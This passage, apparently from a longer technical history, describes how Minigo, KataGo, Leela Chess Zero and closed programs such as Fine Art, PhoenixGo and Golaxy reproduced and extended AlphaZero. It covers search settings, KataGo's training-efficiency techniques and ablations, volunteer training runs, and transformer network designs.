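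One was the value that the search assumes for a move it has never tried, which Leela Zero had addressed with a penalty. Minigo had used the value of the current position. DeepMind's paper gives the starting value as 0, which means an even game on a scale from −1 to +1. In September, Minigo's developers tried using 0, as the paper said. Suppose Black is slightly ahead, so that most sensible moves lead to a value of 0.2. When White is to move, every untried move looks better than the tried ones, so the search visits them all. When Black is to move, every untried move looks worse, so the search hardly explores any move after the first. The losing side wastes its visits on bad moves and loses even more often. The rate of mistaken resignations soon fluctuated uncontrollably, and the developers stopped the run after three days.

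Several runs later, Minigo's developers read on a Leela Chess Zero forum that AlphaGo Zero had treated untried moves as losses. This agrees with the AlphaGo Zero paper if the search code counted a loss as 0 and a win as 1. The developers had earlier dismissed the setting as pathological because it makes the search follow one line deeply before trying another. They switched to it partway through a run, and the network became much stronger. It soon beat Leela Zero's network #157, the last of that project's 15-block networks.

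It was also the first Minigo network that could read ladders consistently. The way the search divides its visits must therefore contribute to the ladder weakness, so the convolutional layers that Tian and colleagues suspected can't be the whole cause. The network's results against outside programs persuaded the developers that the improvement was real and didn't come only from easy wins over older networks that couldn't read ladders. A fresh run that used the new setting from the start ended slightly stronger.

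*Minigo* (2019), the project's workshop paper, reports that ten days of training on 800 TPUs produced a program that plays evenly with Leela Zero and ELF. That is about 22 TPU-years for the successful run alone. Working out how to do it had taken more than ten months and many failed or disappointing runs.

### Companies that kept their programs closed

Several companies built comparable programs and released little or nothing. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, developed Fine Art but did not release it. Its research laboratory built the program with a team of 13, according to the technology news site TechNode (2017). Synced (2017), another technology publication, reported that from mid-February 2017, eight months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, Fine Art won around 90% of its online games against national and world champions. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a report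 from January 2018 that Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then one of the world's best players, after giving him a two-stone handicap.

A separate team of Tencent engineers, who worked on machine translation for WeChat, built PhoenixGo from the AlphaGo Zero paper. The WeChat Backend Team's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources* explains that they used thousands of idle WeChat servers. By late January 2018 the program was playing professionals online. TechNode (2018) reported that in April it reached 200 wins in a row and then won an international tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou. In May, Tencent published the playing program and a 20-block network, but not the training code, which the team considered too closely tied to the company's internal systems to release.

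Golaxy, from the Beijing company Thinker Technology, beat Ke Jie in Fuzhou on April 27, 2018. The company's own *Golaxy Brief Introduction* also claims 28 wins in 30 earlier games against professionals, in which Golaxy played White without the usual compensation points. These programs differ most in what an outsider could obtain:

| Program | Trained weights | Training code | Self-play data |
|---|---|---|---|
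| ELF OpenGo | yes | yes | 20 million games |
| Minigo | yes | yes | for most networks up to the 13th version |
| PhoenixGo | yes | no | no |
| Fine Art | no | no | no |
| Golaxy | no | no | no |

Facebook AI Research acknowledged that few researchers could afford to repeat its training, so it published the games and 1,500 intermediate networks to let others study the process.

### Whether open projects sped the field up

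Very strong Go programs would have appeared without open projects. Fine Art was beating champions before Leela Zero existed, and PhoenixGo and Golaxy reached the top within about six months of the AlphaGo Zero paper, before Facebook released anything. The developers of PhoenixGo and Golaxy could have consulted Leela Zero's code, which was already public, but they credit DeepMind's publications. The WeChat team wrote that the paper had allowed engineers with no expertise in Go to build PhoenixGo. In Gao's *Chinese AI Go program wins faceoff with top player Ke Jie*, Golaxy's chairman, Jin Xing, said that his program had learned from the AlphaGo paper and then gone beyond it. A published method was apparently sufficient for companies with enough engineers and machines.

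Open releases probably saved more time for everyone else. Minigo had Google's hardware but still fell short until its developers found one detail on another project's forum. Leela Zero gained a stronger opponent and better training games from ELF, and its developers in turn noticed within a day that the match was unfair. Even with this help, Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level, as Wu noted. A user in the thread by roy7 and colleagues posted the result of a later match at equal thinking time, in which ELF's second version beat Leela Zero's network #213 by 19 games to 18. The volunteers had caught up, partly by training on ELF's games.

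Without open weights, players would also have depended on companies for access. In Facebook's own announcement, a Korea Baduk Association official said that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using ELF to analyse games. Fine Art became the official training program of the Chinese national team, according to the online magazine Sixth Tone.

Closed programs may also have contained improvements that the rest of the field could not use. The American Go E-Journal's *Golaxy, ELF OpenGo and Fine Art carry on AlphaGo’s pioneering work* (2018) reported Jin's claim that Golaxy could match AlphaGo after playing far fewer games. If so, the method would have been valuable to every team short of hardware, but outsiders could not test the claim or build on the method without the network or the training code.

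## KataGo: learning Go with far less computation

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, released the Go program KataGo in 2019. It follows AlphaZero's general method, but it became stronger than ELF OpenGo's final network using about a fiftieth of the computation.

Wu wrote on Jane Street's blog that KataGo began as a personal research project outside work. He soon had ideas he could test only through self-play, which needs a great deal of computing power, and the firm helped him get it. His first results, in early 2019, came from short and medium-length runs. He estimated very roughly that, with his techniques, training reached strong professional level up to five times faster than Leela Zero's had, and that some early parts of training were almost 100 times faster.

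### Nineteen days on fewer than 30 GPUs

The main run in the final version of the paper took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games. It used at most 28 V100s, the same data-centre GPU that Facebook used for ELF. Up to 24 of them played games, two ran the gating matches, and one or two trained networks. The run used about 27 GPUs on average, for a total of 1.4 GPU-years. For ELF, Wu counts 74 GPU-years instead of the full run's 88, because Facebook chose its final network from before the end of the run.

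KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones. While one network generated games, another GPU trained the next size on the same data, and the larger network took over once its loss had fallen to the level of the smaller one. Wu rated the best network of each size at 1,600 visits per move, with ELF's final network at about zero:

| Blocks × channels | Finished after | Games so far | Elo against ELF | Rough level |
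|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 96 | 18 hours | 0.4 million | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 × 128 | 1.75 days | 1.0 million | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 × 192 | 7.5 days | 2.5 million | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 × 256 | 19 days | 4.2 million | +76 | superhuman |

Wu also ran three 400-game matches against ELF on ELF's own engine. KataGo won 239 games in the match with equal visits, and 246 and 254 in the two with equal time, a modest lead of 69 to 96 Elo points.

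Wu could make this comparison because the opposing networks' weights were public. Besides ELF, KataGo's opponents included roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from #30 to #225, and the final ratings are based on about 21,000 games. AlphaZero was not available, so the factor of 50 describes KataGo's advantage over ELF, not AlphaZero.

KataGo kept gating but relaxed it. A new network has to win only 100 of 200 test games, so one as strong as the current network passes slightly more than half the time, compared with one time in fifty under AlphaGo Zero's rule. The test still rejects a badly damaged network. Each candidate is also a weighted average of several recent snapshots, which smooths out some of the fluctuation between training steps.

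### The measure behind the factor of 50

GPU-years depend on how well the code uses the hardware, so Wu also estimated the arithmetic that self-play required. He assumed that evaluating one position with a network of b blocks and c channels costs

b × c²

The number of channels is squared because a convolution connects every input channel to every output channel. The smallest network in the table comes to 6 × 96² = 55,296 and the largest to 20 × 256² = 1,310,720, so one evaluation by the largest takes about as much computation as 24 by the smallest. Wu counted KataGo's evaluations at each size. For ELF, he multiplied the average length of a game by 1,600 visits per move and subtracted 20% for evaluations the program could reuse. KataGo again used about one-fiftieth as much computation as ELF.

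Wu calls the measure crude. It leaves out the computation used to train the networks and play the gating matches, and real speed does not follow the formula closely. Braun timed 12-block chess networks on one graphics card in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). Cutting the channels from 128 to 96 should have made evaluation 78% faster but made it only 28% faster, and a network with 112 channels was slower than the one with 128. Wu's formula may understate the computing time KataGo's small early networks needed.

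The hardware count avoids this problem because it includes all the GPUs, and it gives nearly the same ratio (74 / 1.4 ≈ 53). But it is biased in KataGo's favor, because ELF used 2,000 GPUs to finish in two weeks, and coordinating that many machines wastes computation that a small cluster would not. Neither count includes the trial runs in which Wu developed his techniques.

Wu estimates that KataGo needed about a tenth of the computation Leela Zero did. This estimate is cautious because Leela Zero's last networks were twice as deep as KataGo's and had learned partly from ELF's games.

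### Fast and full searches

The two heads of the network benefit from different kinds of games. The value head learns from results, and each game has only one, so it benefits from more games even if the moves are slightly worse. DeepMind had trained a decent value network for the first AlphaGo on games played without search. The policy head learns from the search, which must be deep enough to find something the policy did not already predict. Henrik Forsten had posted informal tests on Leela Zero's issue tracker suggesting that the best number of visits for the policy was close to AlphaZero's 800.

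AlphaZero uses the same number of visits for every move and so has to compromise. Wu's solution, playout cap randomization, gives a full search to a random quarter of the moves and a fast search to the rest. Only the positions with a full search become training examples. At the start of the run, a full search had 600 visits and a fast one 100, for an average of

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225

With the same computation, KataGo can therefore play about 2.7 times as many games as a program that makes 600 visits on every move, which gives the value head 2.7 times as many results. Each game yields a quarter as many policy examples, so the policy head still gets about two thirds as many in total (2.7 × 0.25). After two days, Wu raised the visit limits to 1,000 and 200, which brings the average to 400.

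The fast searches run without random noise so that their moves, which are not used for training, are as strong as possible with 100 visits. In shorter test runs, Wu found that the method outperformed fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 visits.

### Exploring without learning bad moves

Wu noticed that the noise AlphaZero adds at the root of the search isn't always enough to uncover a good move. Such a move can look bad on its first evaluation, and the search then abandons it. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to every root move that has received at least one:

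n = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after the noise is added, and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 0.03 gets at least six visits out of 600 and at least 12 out of 2,400, so its guaranteed share falls from 1% to 0.5% as the search goes on.

Most of the moves that the noise promotes are bad. AlphaZero trains its policy on the visit counts, so forced visits would train the network to favor bad moves. KataGo therefore removes them from the training label, a step that Wu calls policy target pruning. It subtracts up to n visits from every move except the most visited one. Each subtraction raises the move's exploration bonus, and KataGo stops before the move's PUCT score reaches that of the most visited move. A move that turned out well keeps its visits, because the search would have visited it without being forced to. Any move left with a single visit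 is dropped from the label.

Wu considers the separation more important than this use of it. The spread of visits that works best for finding moves may not be the best one for the network to imitate, and once the two are separate, a developer can change the search without disturbing what the network learns.

### What the network sees and predicts

A convolutional layer processes only a small area around each point, so information from one side of the board takes many layers to reach the other. Some Go tactics depend on this distant information. In a ko, two players could capture the same stone back and forth forever, so the rules forbid recapturing at once. To recapture, a player first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Whether the fight is worth starting depends on how many such threats exist across the whole board.

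KataGo's network handles this with global pooling. In two or three places, the network calculates the average and maximum of some of its channels over the entire board. Another layer turns these numbers into adjustments, which are added to the remaining channels at every point on the board. Image-recognition researchers had already published a similar design, and Wu notes that Minigo and Leela Chess Zero were using related ones.

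The next group of changes gives the network more to predict. One extra output predicts the opponent's reply to the current move. The program never uses this prediction in play, and its weight in the loss is 15% of the main policy's, but learning it improves the layers that all the outputs share. Yuandong Tian, later the lead author of the ELF paper, and Yan Zhu introduced the idea in Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program that learned from human games.

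Other outputs predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. Suppose Black loses because White captures a group in one corner. AlphaZero's network learns only that the position was lost, and it needs many similar games to link the loss to the captured group. KataGo's network is also trained on the final owner of each of the 361 points, and its errors are concentrated in the corner it misjudged.

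Wu uses two penalties for the score prediction. The first is smaller when the network gave more probability to the exact result. The second compares cumulative probabilities, so it grows with the distance between the predicted and actual scores. When the network is certain of a score, the second penalty is 2 before weighting if that score is two points off, and 40 if it is 40 points off.

KataGo never resigns in self-play because games must be finished to get a final score. This also avoids the false resignations that occurred in ELF and Minigo. When one side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches with fewer visits and records fewer of the positions, which keeps the extra computation small.

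Finally, KataGo's network receives some facts about Go that AlphaZero's had to learn. The input marks chains of stones with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points), areas that are safe even if their owner never defends them, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. ELF's network never learned to read ladders reliably, whereas KataGo uses ordinary code to read them. These inputs make the method less general than AlphaZero's, though KataGo still starts from random play and uses no human games or strategic advice.

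### What each technique contributed

Wu measured the techniques' effects with ablations, training runs of about two days that each left out one component. The Elo column gives each run's strength after equal computation, and the factor is how much longer the run without the component would take to match the full version.

| Component removed | Elo | Factor | Earlier public work |
|---|---|---|---|
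| None | 1,329 | 1.00 | |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 | visit tests on Leela Zero's tracker |
| Forced visits and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 | |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 | image recognition |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 | Darkforest |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 | CGI |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 | earlier Go networks |

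The developers of the Go program CGI had predicted similar quantities from human games. Wu's contribution was to apply their idea and Darkforest's to self-play. He also used the techniques from Leela Zero, and a small adjustment to the root policy from its offshoot, SAI. Golaxy, the closed Chinese program, also seemed able to predict scores, but Wu knew of no publication explaining how. He could build on CGI and Darkforest because their developers had published their methods.

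The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four, which could apply to other games, multiply to about 3.6, and the two that rely on features of Go multiply to about 2.6. Multiplying them assumes that the techniques work independently, which the runs did not test.

That leaves a gap between 9 and 50. Wu suspects the runs were too short. Global pooling, forced visits with pruning, and predicting the opponent's reply all had little effect at first and more later, so their benefit might have kept growing if the runs had lasted longer than two days. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation, but he did not have the hardware to check this by repeating ELF's or AlphaZero's training.

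Two further differences probably matter. KataGo's network grew during training, but all the ablation runs used the same growth schedule, so the table does not show its benefit. By Wu's formula, generating the same training examples with the 20-block network throughout would have taken roughly one and a half times as much computation, although a larger network might have needed fewer examples. ELF also made 1,600 search visits on every move, four times KataGo's later average, while the ablation runs tested fixed searches of at most 600 visits.

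The factor of 50 is therefore a fair comparison of two finished systems, but it should not be credited to the six techniques alone. The evidence suggests that they made training about nine times faster, in runs that stopped at around professional strength.

### Handicaps, board sizes and scores

Wu also wanted KataGo to be useful to amateurs who study their own games. Most re-implementations of AlphaZero in Go could play on only one board size under one set of rules. KataGo trained a single network on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, with varying rules and compensation for White. About 5% of its games gave Black extra moves at the start, and another 5% began with odd openings, so that the network would also learn from positions that strong players never reach. Wu thinks these settings had little effect on how quickly the program learned.

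A program that cares only about winning has no reason to prefer a 20-point win to a half-point win. KataGo adds a small bonus for points. On a 19×19 board it is

0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / 19)

where x is the final lead and x₀ is the lead that the network expected when the search began. Finishing 19 points better than expected earns 0.2, while turning a loss into a win is worth 2. The program therefore plays for points but will rarely risk the game for them. The bonus also helps it play sensibly in handicap games, which other programs trained only by self-play found difficult.

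### The volunteer run

After the 19-day run, Wu trained a new series of networks called g170, which learned faster thanks to further improvements, according to KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*. That series ended in June 2020. On November 28, volunteers took over from its last networks in a public run called kata1, which works much like Leela Zero's. The figures below come from KataGo's website at three dates:

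| | Early 2024 | July 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors so far | 1,092 | 1,413 | 1,520 |
| Training games so far | 59.7 million | 95.3 million | 106.3 million |
| Games in the latest week | 132,000 | 133,000 | 408,000 |
| Networks so far | 732 | 944 | 958 |

Five of the 1,520 contributors produced about a third of all the games, according to the totals on KataGo's website.

The project does not publish its total computation, but its data allow a rough estimate. The volunteers have generated 5.4 billion training examples, 22 times as many as the 19-day run. If each example had taken as much computation as in that run, the total would be about 31 V100-years. The volunteers' networks are much larger, so the real figure is probably several times higher and may well exceed the computation Facebook used for ELF. KataGo's methods made it possible to reach ELF's level with little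 computation, but getting far beyond that level still took a lot.

Some of the later gains came from better search with unchanged networks. In the forum post *KataGo v1.7.0 is released*, Wu estimated that one change to the search added 20 to 60 Elo points. Writing under the username lightvector in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), Wu estimated that further changes added about 75 points. In 2022, KataGo replaced the search tree with a graph, so different move orders leading to the same position share their results.

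In January 2022 the volunteers moved to a network with 60 blocks. A year later the project introduced a design with 18 larger blocks, each containing smaller blocks. It was about as strong as the 60-block network but ran faster. According to KataGo's *Releases*, such networks also train faster and learn more effectively. A larger version with 28 blocks followed in May 2024.

Outsiders also contributed whole networks. In March 2026 the project added one from a researcher known as hzy, whose work was sponsored by the company ZhiziGo. Hzy had trained it mostly on KataGo's public games, using a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). In April an even larger network from hzy and ZhiziGo began generating games for the main run. In July it was the strongest network with a reliable rating, according to KataGo.

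In the summer of 2026 the project replaced the convolutional design with transformers, which let every point on the board draw information directly from every other point. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, was the first official release to support them. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all of KataGo's earlier models. The volunteers' computers began switching to them on August 25, and by autumn a transformer was the strongest network with a reliable rating. The developers suspect that training problems still hold the transformers back.

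KataGo's improvement since 2020 is hard to measure. The project rates its networks only against each other, which may inflate the ratings slightly, and at equal visits, which favours large, slow networks. The project estimates that each doubling of speed is worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network that takes twice as long per visit needs a lead of about that size to be as strong in the same amount of time. Matches against other programs give a more independent measure. As of 2024, the project reported that KataGo won more than 80% or 90% of its games against various benchmark opponents, even when it gave them a large advantage in computing power. None of these figures capture a weakness described in *Adversarial policies in Go*: a program trained to exploit KataGo's mistakes, rather than to play well in general, can beat it and other superhuman programs.

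### Trying the methods in chess

KataGo's ablations all used Go, so they could not show whether the savings carry over to other games. In a September 2026 study that partly tests this, Bertil Braun trained a chess program from random weights on a rented machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The run took two and a half days and cost $43.20.

With 100,000 visits per move, which Braun estimates takes under five seconds, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13, a 2021 engine, when Stockfish was limited to 200,000 positions per move. That corresponds to a rating of 3,251, with a 95% interval from 3,206 to 3,297. The interval accounts for chance in the match results but not for any error in the scale Braun used to rate Stockfish 13. He puts the program roughly 400 points below the upper end of that scale. Without search, the same network was rated 1,658.

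Braun used most of KataGo's ideas but rejected the best known of them:

| KataGo's technique | In Braun's program |
|---|---|
| Fast and full searches | tried and dropped |
| Forced visits and pruning | kept |
| Global pooling | kept |
| Predicting the next move | kept |
| Predicting ownership and score | no counterpart; predicts remaining game length |
| Growing the network | kept, for one step up in size |

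Braun had tried full searches of 600 visits on a quarter of the moves and fast searches of 150 on the rest. The fast searches took 43% of the computation but supplied no policy examples. This can help in Go, where games are long and each result takes a lot of computation to produce. But Braun's chess games averaged only 104 moves, counting both sides, and his value head was already learning well. The fast searches also finished early and left the graphics cards partly idle, with only 86 of 320 slots in use at one stage. He returned to a fixed number of visits, which he raised in steps during the run.

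Braun found no sign that the extra games made up for the lost policy examples, but he reports no long matched run that isolates the technique's effect on strength, so it could still help in chess. He also has little evidence for the techniques he kept. Global pooling seemed to speed up learning without a clear difference in final strength, and he no longer has the results of that comparison. He ran most of his component tests only once or for a short time, and he attributes the final rating to the whole system. His study shows that a program with most of KataGo's methods can learn strong chess very cheaply, but not how much of the saving comes from those methods. The $43.20 also excludes the cost of the experiments that led to the final recipe.

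Two of Braun's other results differ from KataGo's experience in Go. He tested a search graph, which avoided fewer than 0.2% of network evaluations and made the search about 8% slower. Chess positions that look the same often differ in castling rights or in the count towards a draw, so the program can rarely treat them as one. He also tried attention, the mechanism at the core of transformers. His best version made slightly better predictions than a convolutional network on positions kept out of training, but it ran at less than half the speed of his reference network, so he kept convolutions.

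One of his mistakes was to let a larger network take over on the basis of its training loss, as Wu had done. Extra training on the same games had lowered that network's loss without making it a better player, and it was about 270 Elo points weaker than the network it replaced. He then required the larger network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches before taking over.

Braun had also tried to save computation in long endgames by searching them less and leaving them out of the main training data. The program then failed to convert winning positions, and around 30% of games reached the length limit without a result. He had to label those games with an estimate from a shallow search, and the poor labels made the network worse at finishing later games. KataGo also searches less once a game is nearly decided, but it plays every game to the end, so it always has a real result to learn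 from.

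## Leela Chess Zero: from a copy of AlphaZero to new network designs

Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero from Go to chess in January 2018. He had already built Fishtest, the system that tests changes to Stockfish on volunteers' computers. The new project, Leela Chess Zero, relied on volunteers as Leela Zero had. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Alexander Lyashuk and others soon rewrote the program for speed and called it Lc0. Its early networks ranged from 6 blocks with 64 filters to 20 blocks with 256. By Wu's measure, the largest needs about 53 times as much computation per position as the smallest.

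### From first games to tournament titles

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that Leela Chess Zero had beaten a grandmaster by April 2018. It cites a news report headlined "GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero", so the program had probably won a game rather than a match.

Most of the evidence for Leela's later strength comes from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online competition with several divisions. The two best engines in the top division play a 100-game superfinal.

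| TCEC event | Leela's result |
|---|---|
| Season 12, April 2018 | first tournament |
| Season 13, August 2018 | won the fourth division, came third in the third |
| Season 14, to February 2019 | lost the superfinal to Stockfish, 49.5–50.5 |
| Cup 2, February 2019 | won |
| Season 15, May 2019 | beat Stockfish in the superfinal, 53.5–46.5 |
| Season 16, September 2019 | third in the top division |
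| Season 17, April 2020 | beat Stockfish in the superfinal, 52.5–47.5 |

In Season 16, Leela finished behind Stockfish and AllieStein, an engine that shared some of Leela's own graphics-card code.

These margins are small. In the Season 15 superfinal, Leela won 14 games, lost 7 and drew 79. If each decisive game had been a coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one match out of five. The results show that Leela had caught up with the best conventional engine, but not that it was clearly better.

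Tournament results also depend on the organisers' choice of hardware. Leela runs best on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary processors, so the two can't compete on equal machines. In Season 17, Stockfish had 176 processor threads, according to Leela Chess Zero's blog. At the turn of 2025–26, Leela was using two A100 data-centre GPUs in one competition and eight RTX 5090 graphics cards in another. In the forum thread *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, Uski put the price of the eight cards at about €20,000 and reckoned that a €500 processor would serve Stockfish as well.

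### What changed after the Science paper

DeepMind published the full AlphaZero paper on December 6, 2018. A day later, the Leela Chess Zero project posted its first list of differences between the two systems in *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018). One difference was the randomness in training games. AlphaZero chose moves at random, in proportion to their visits, only for the first 15 moves by each side. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) names Leela's "temperature" settings, which control this randomness, as the main reason for its poor endgames. A random move late in the game can throw away a win, and the network then trains on a winning position labeled with the wrong result.

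The paper also settled how AlphaZero treats a move that its search has never tried. AlphaZero assumes that the move loses, the same setting that strengthened Minigo. Leela had instead estimated the move's value from the position before it.

The pseudocode left some questions open. In *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the TalkChess forum, a Leela developer called crem asked whether the published search constants were meant for move values from −1 to 1 or from 0 to 1. This matters because two moves that differ by 0.2 on the first scale differ by only 0.1 on the second, so the same exploration bonus has twice as much influence on the second scale. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, answered questions in the thread about the training settings.

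Until about December 17, the project tested what it had learned. It concluded that AlphaZero's parameters were good and that "policy sharpening", which concentrates probability on the most likely moves, was bad. It also found that changing settings mid-run made the results hard to interpret, because the network still carried the effects of the earlier settings.

### Did the volunteers confirm DeepMind's result?

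Tanksley and Wunsch present Leela Chess Zero as an independent confirmation of AlphaZero that "leaves no question of the efficacy of the original contribution". They ran no experiments of their own but relied on the project's history. They date the program's release slightly too early, to late 2017, when only Leela Zero existed.

They are right on the central point. Leela's developers wrote their own code, started from random play and used ordinary people's computers, and their program reached the level of the strongest conventional engine. The test was also better than those available in Go. Stockfish is public, so Leela could play later versions of the engine that AlphaZero had played, in a tournament that neither team ran.

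But the project could not confirm AlphaZero's training time, which Tanksley and Wunsch give as nine hours on hardware that only DeepMind had. Leela trained for months on a changing collection of home computers and free cloud GPUs, so its progress can't show whether nine hours on thousands of TPUs would have been enough.

Leela also did not reproduce AlphaZero's match against Stockfish. AlphaZero scored 57.5% over 1,000 games, a lead of about 52 Elo points, while Leela's win in Season 15 corresponds to a lead of about 24. Leela faced a newer Stockfish under different conditions, so its smaller lead neither contradicts nor confirms DeepMind's result.

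The confirmation was also not fully independent. When Leela won the TCEC Cup in February 2019, its developers had received DeepMind's pseudocode and Lai's answers two months earlier. Leela's rise began before that help arrived, since Season 14 started in November, but its titles don't show that the 2017 preprint alone was enough.

A more direct comparison became possible when Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaZero's accuracy on chess puzzles in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Leela's developers tested their own networks on 1,000 difficult puzzles of the same kind. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that T30, an older network with AlphaZero's architecture, was about as accurate as AlphaZero. The test used no search, so it compares only the networks, and the two groups may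 have used different puzzles. It is still the closest available check on whether the volunteers' network had learned as much chess as DeepMind's.

### New outputs and stored games

In chess, AlphaZero's value head can give a value of zero to both a dead draw and a sharp position that either side may win. Leela's developers replaced this single number with three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss. Probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10% give an expected result of zero, as do 45%, 10% and 45%, but a player who needs a win should prefer the second position.

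Another output predicts how many moves remain in the game. Leela was trained only to get the best result, however long it took, so it often moved its pieces back and forth in won positions. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) proposed using the prediction to choose shorter wins, both in play and in training games, and to manage the clock.

Leela's volunteers continued the usual self-play, but in a larger departure from AlphaZero, contributors also trained separate networks on the stored games. By 2021 these networks were stronger than the ones from self-play and represented the project in tournaments, according to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021).

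Training new designs on stored games avoids the cost of generating games for each one. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained their largest network on eight A100s with 500 million stored games. At roughly 200 positions a game, that is 100 billion positions, of which training drew about 15 billion. The network would therefore rarely have seen the same position twice, and Monroe and Chalmers found no overfitting.

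A network trained this way can also become stronger than the one that generated its games, because it learns from moves chosen after a search. In early tests, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Chessformer* that it made almost no difference whether the games came from convolutional networks or newer designs. They concluded that the player's strength matters far more than its type of network.

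### Every square as a token

In a convolutional network, information needs at least seven steps to get from a bishop on a1 to a king on h8. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) describes how Leela's networks therefore missed ideas that involved distant squares, such as several pieces lined up behind one another.

From 2022 the project switched to transformers, four years before KataGo did. In language models, transformers process text as a series of pieces called tokens, and Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as one. The attention score that decides how much information square i draws from square j is

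s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + b(i, j)

The network calculates the vectors q(i) and k(j) from its current representations of squares i and j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The score is high when the vectors match well. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to average information from all the squares. It does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each of which can follow a different relation between squares.

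The term b(i, j) depends on the positions of the two squares. Language models often base such a term on distance, because nearby words usually matter more than distant ones. On a chessboard, however, a bishop can travel between opposite corners, which are as far apart as possible, in one move. Leela's developers therefore first let the network learn a separate bias for every pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers for each head. They estimated that this made it play like a network 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

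These biases were the same in every position, although the relation between two squares changes during a game. When pawns block the centre, for example, a distant rook has less influence. The developers' next step, which they called smolgen, generates the biases from the board:

1. The network compresses its representation of all 64 squares into a list of 256 numbers.
2. For each head, it converts that list into another 256 numbers.
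3. It uses these as the proportions in which to mix 256 learned templates, each a full table of 4,096 biases.

All layers share the templates, which saves memory. In one head that Monroe and colleagues examined, the biases covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves towards the end. They now call the method Geometric Attention Bias.

The policy head also changed. It now scores a move by matching the square a piece leaves with the square it reaches, as attention matches two squares. The resulting 64 × 64 table covers every move except pawn promotions, which need a small addition.

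The project's own figures show how quickly the design improved. They compare each transformer with T78, Leela's strongest convolutional network, when both play their top-ranked move without search:

| Network | Date | Parameters | Operations per position | Elo against T78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 million | 12.5 billion | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | 5.6 billion | +13 |
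| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | 4.0 billion | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | 4.2 billion | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | 7.6 billion | +270 |

The largest step, from BT1 to BT2, came with a smaller network. BT2 introduced smolgen, though it also had more attention heads.

### How much stronger the transformers are

Monroe and colleagues tested a 191-million-parameter transformer with the full Leela search against a 195-million-parameter convolutional network that Leela had used in tournaments. The two versions took turns on the same hardware with equal time. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the transformer led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, with a margin of error of 7. At the shortest time limit, it won 846 games and lost 223. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 46 points under similar conditions in the 14 months between versions 16 and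 17.

The paper includes these games because an earlier version lacked them. In a German forum thread, *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, Jung (2026) reposted a statement in which the authors acknowledged that their claims about engine strength "were not justified" and said they had added evidence.

The match compares two finished networks from different training runs, so the architecture may not account for all 100 points. In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of position encoding, Monroe and colleagues trained networks of about four million parameters on the same games. A network with fixed biases based on the distance and direction between squares rated 40 points higher than one with only a learned label for each square, and a network with generated biases rated 83 points higher. A version with generated biases and about 60% of the computation matched the label-only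 network.

The comparison with DeepMind's more recent chess models is less clean. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out how well a transformer could play without any search. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters on ten million games in which Stockfish 16 had evaluated the legal moves. Their model chooses a move by estimating a value for each legal option, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 evaluations. A player that uses the policy head needs only one. The table compares both approaches, with Elo margins of 36 to 40 points:

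| Player without search | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer, policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela transformer, value | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela convolutional, policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela convolutional, value | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

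With one evaluation per move, Leela's transformer outplayed DeepMind's largest model using about 1/56 of the computation, though it solved slightly fewer puzzles. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the encoding, because DeepMind's network treats the board as a line of text, which weakens the connection between opposite corners. But the two networks also learned from different sources of training data, and Monroe and Chalmers note that DeepMind's aim was to imitate a search algorithm, not to build the strongest possible player. The results favour Leela's combination of design and training over DeepMind's, but they don't show how much each part contributed.

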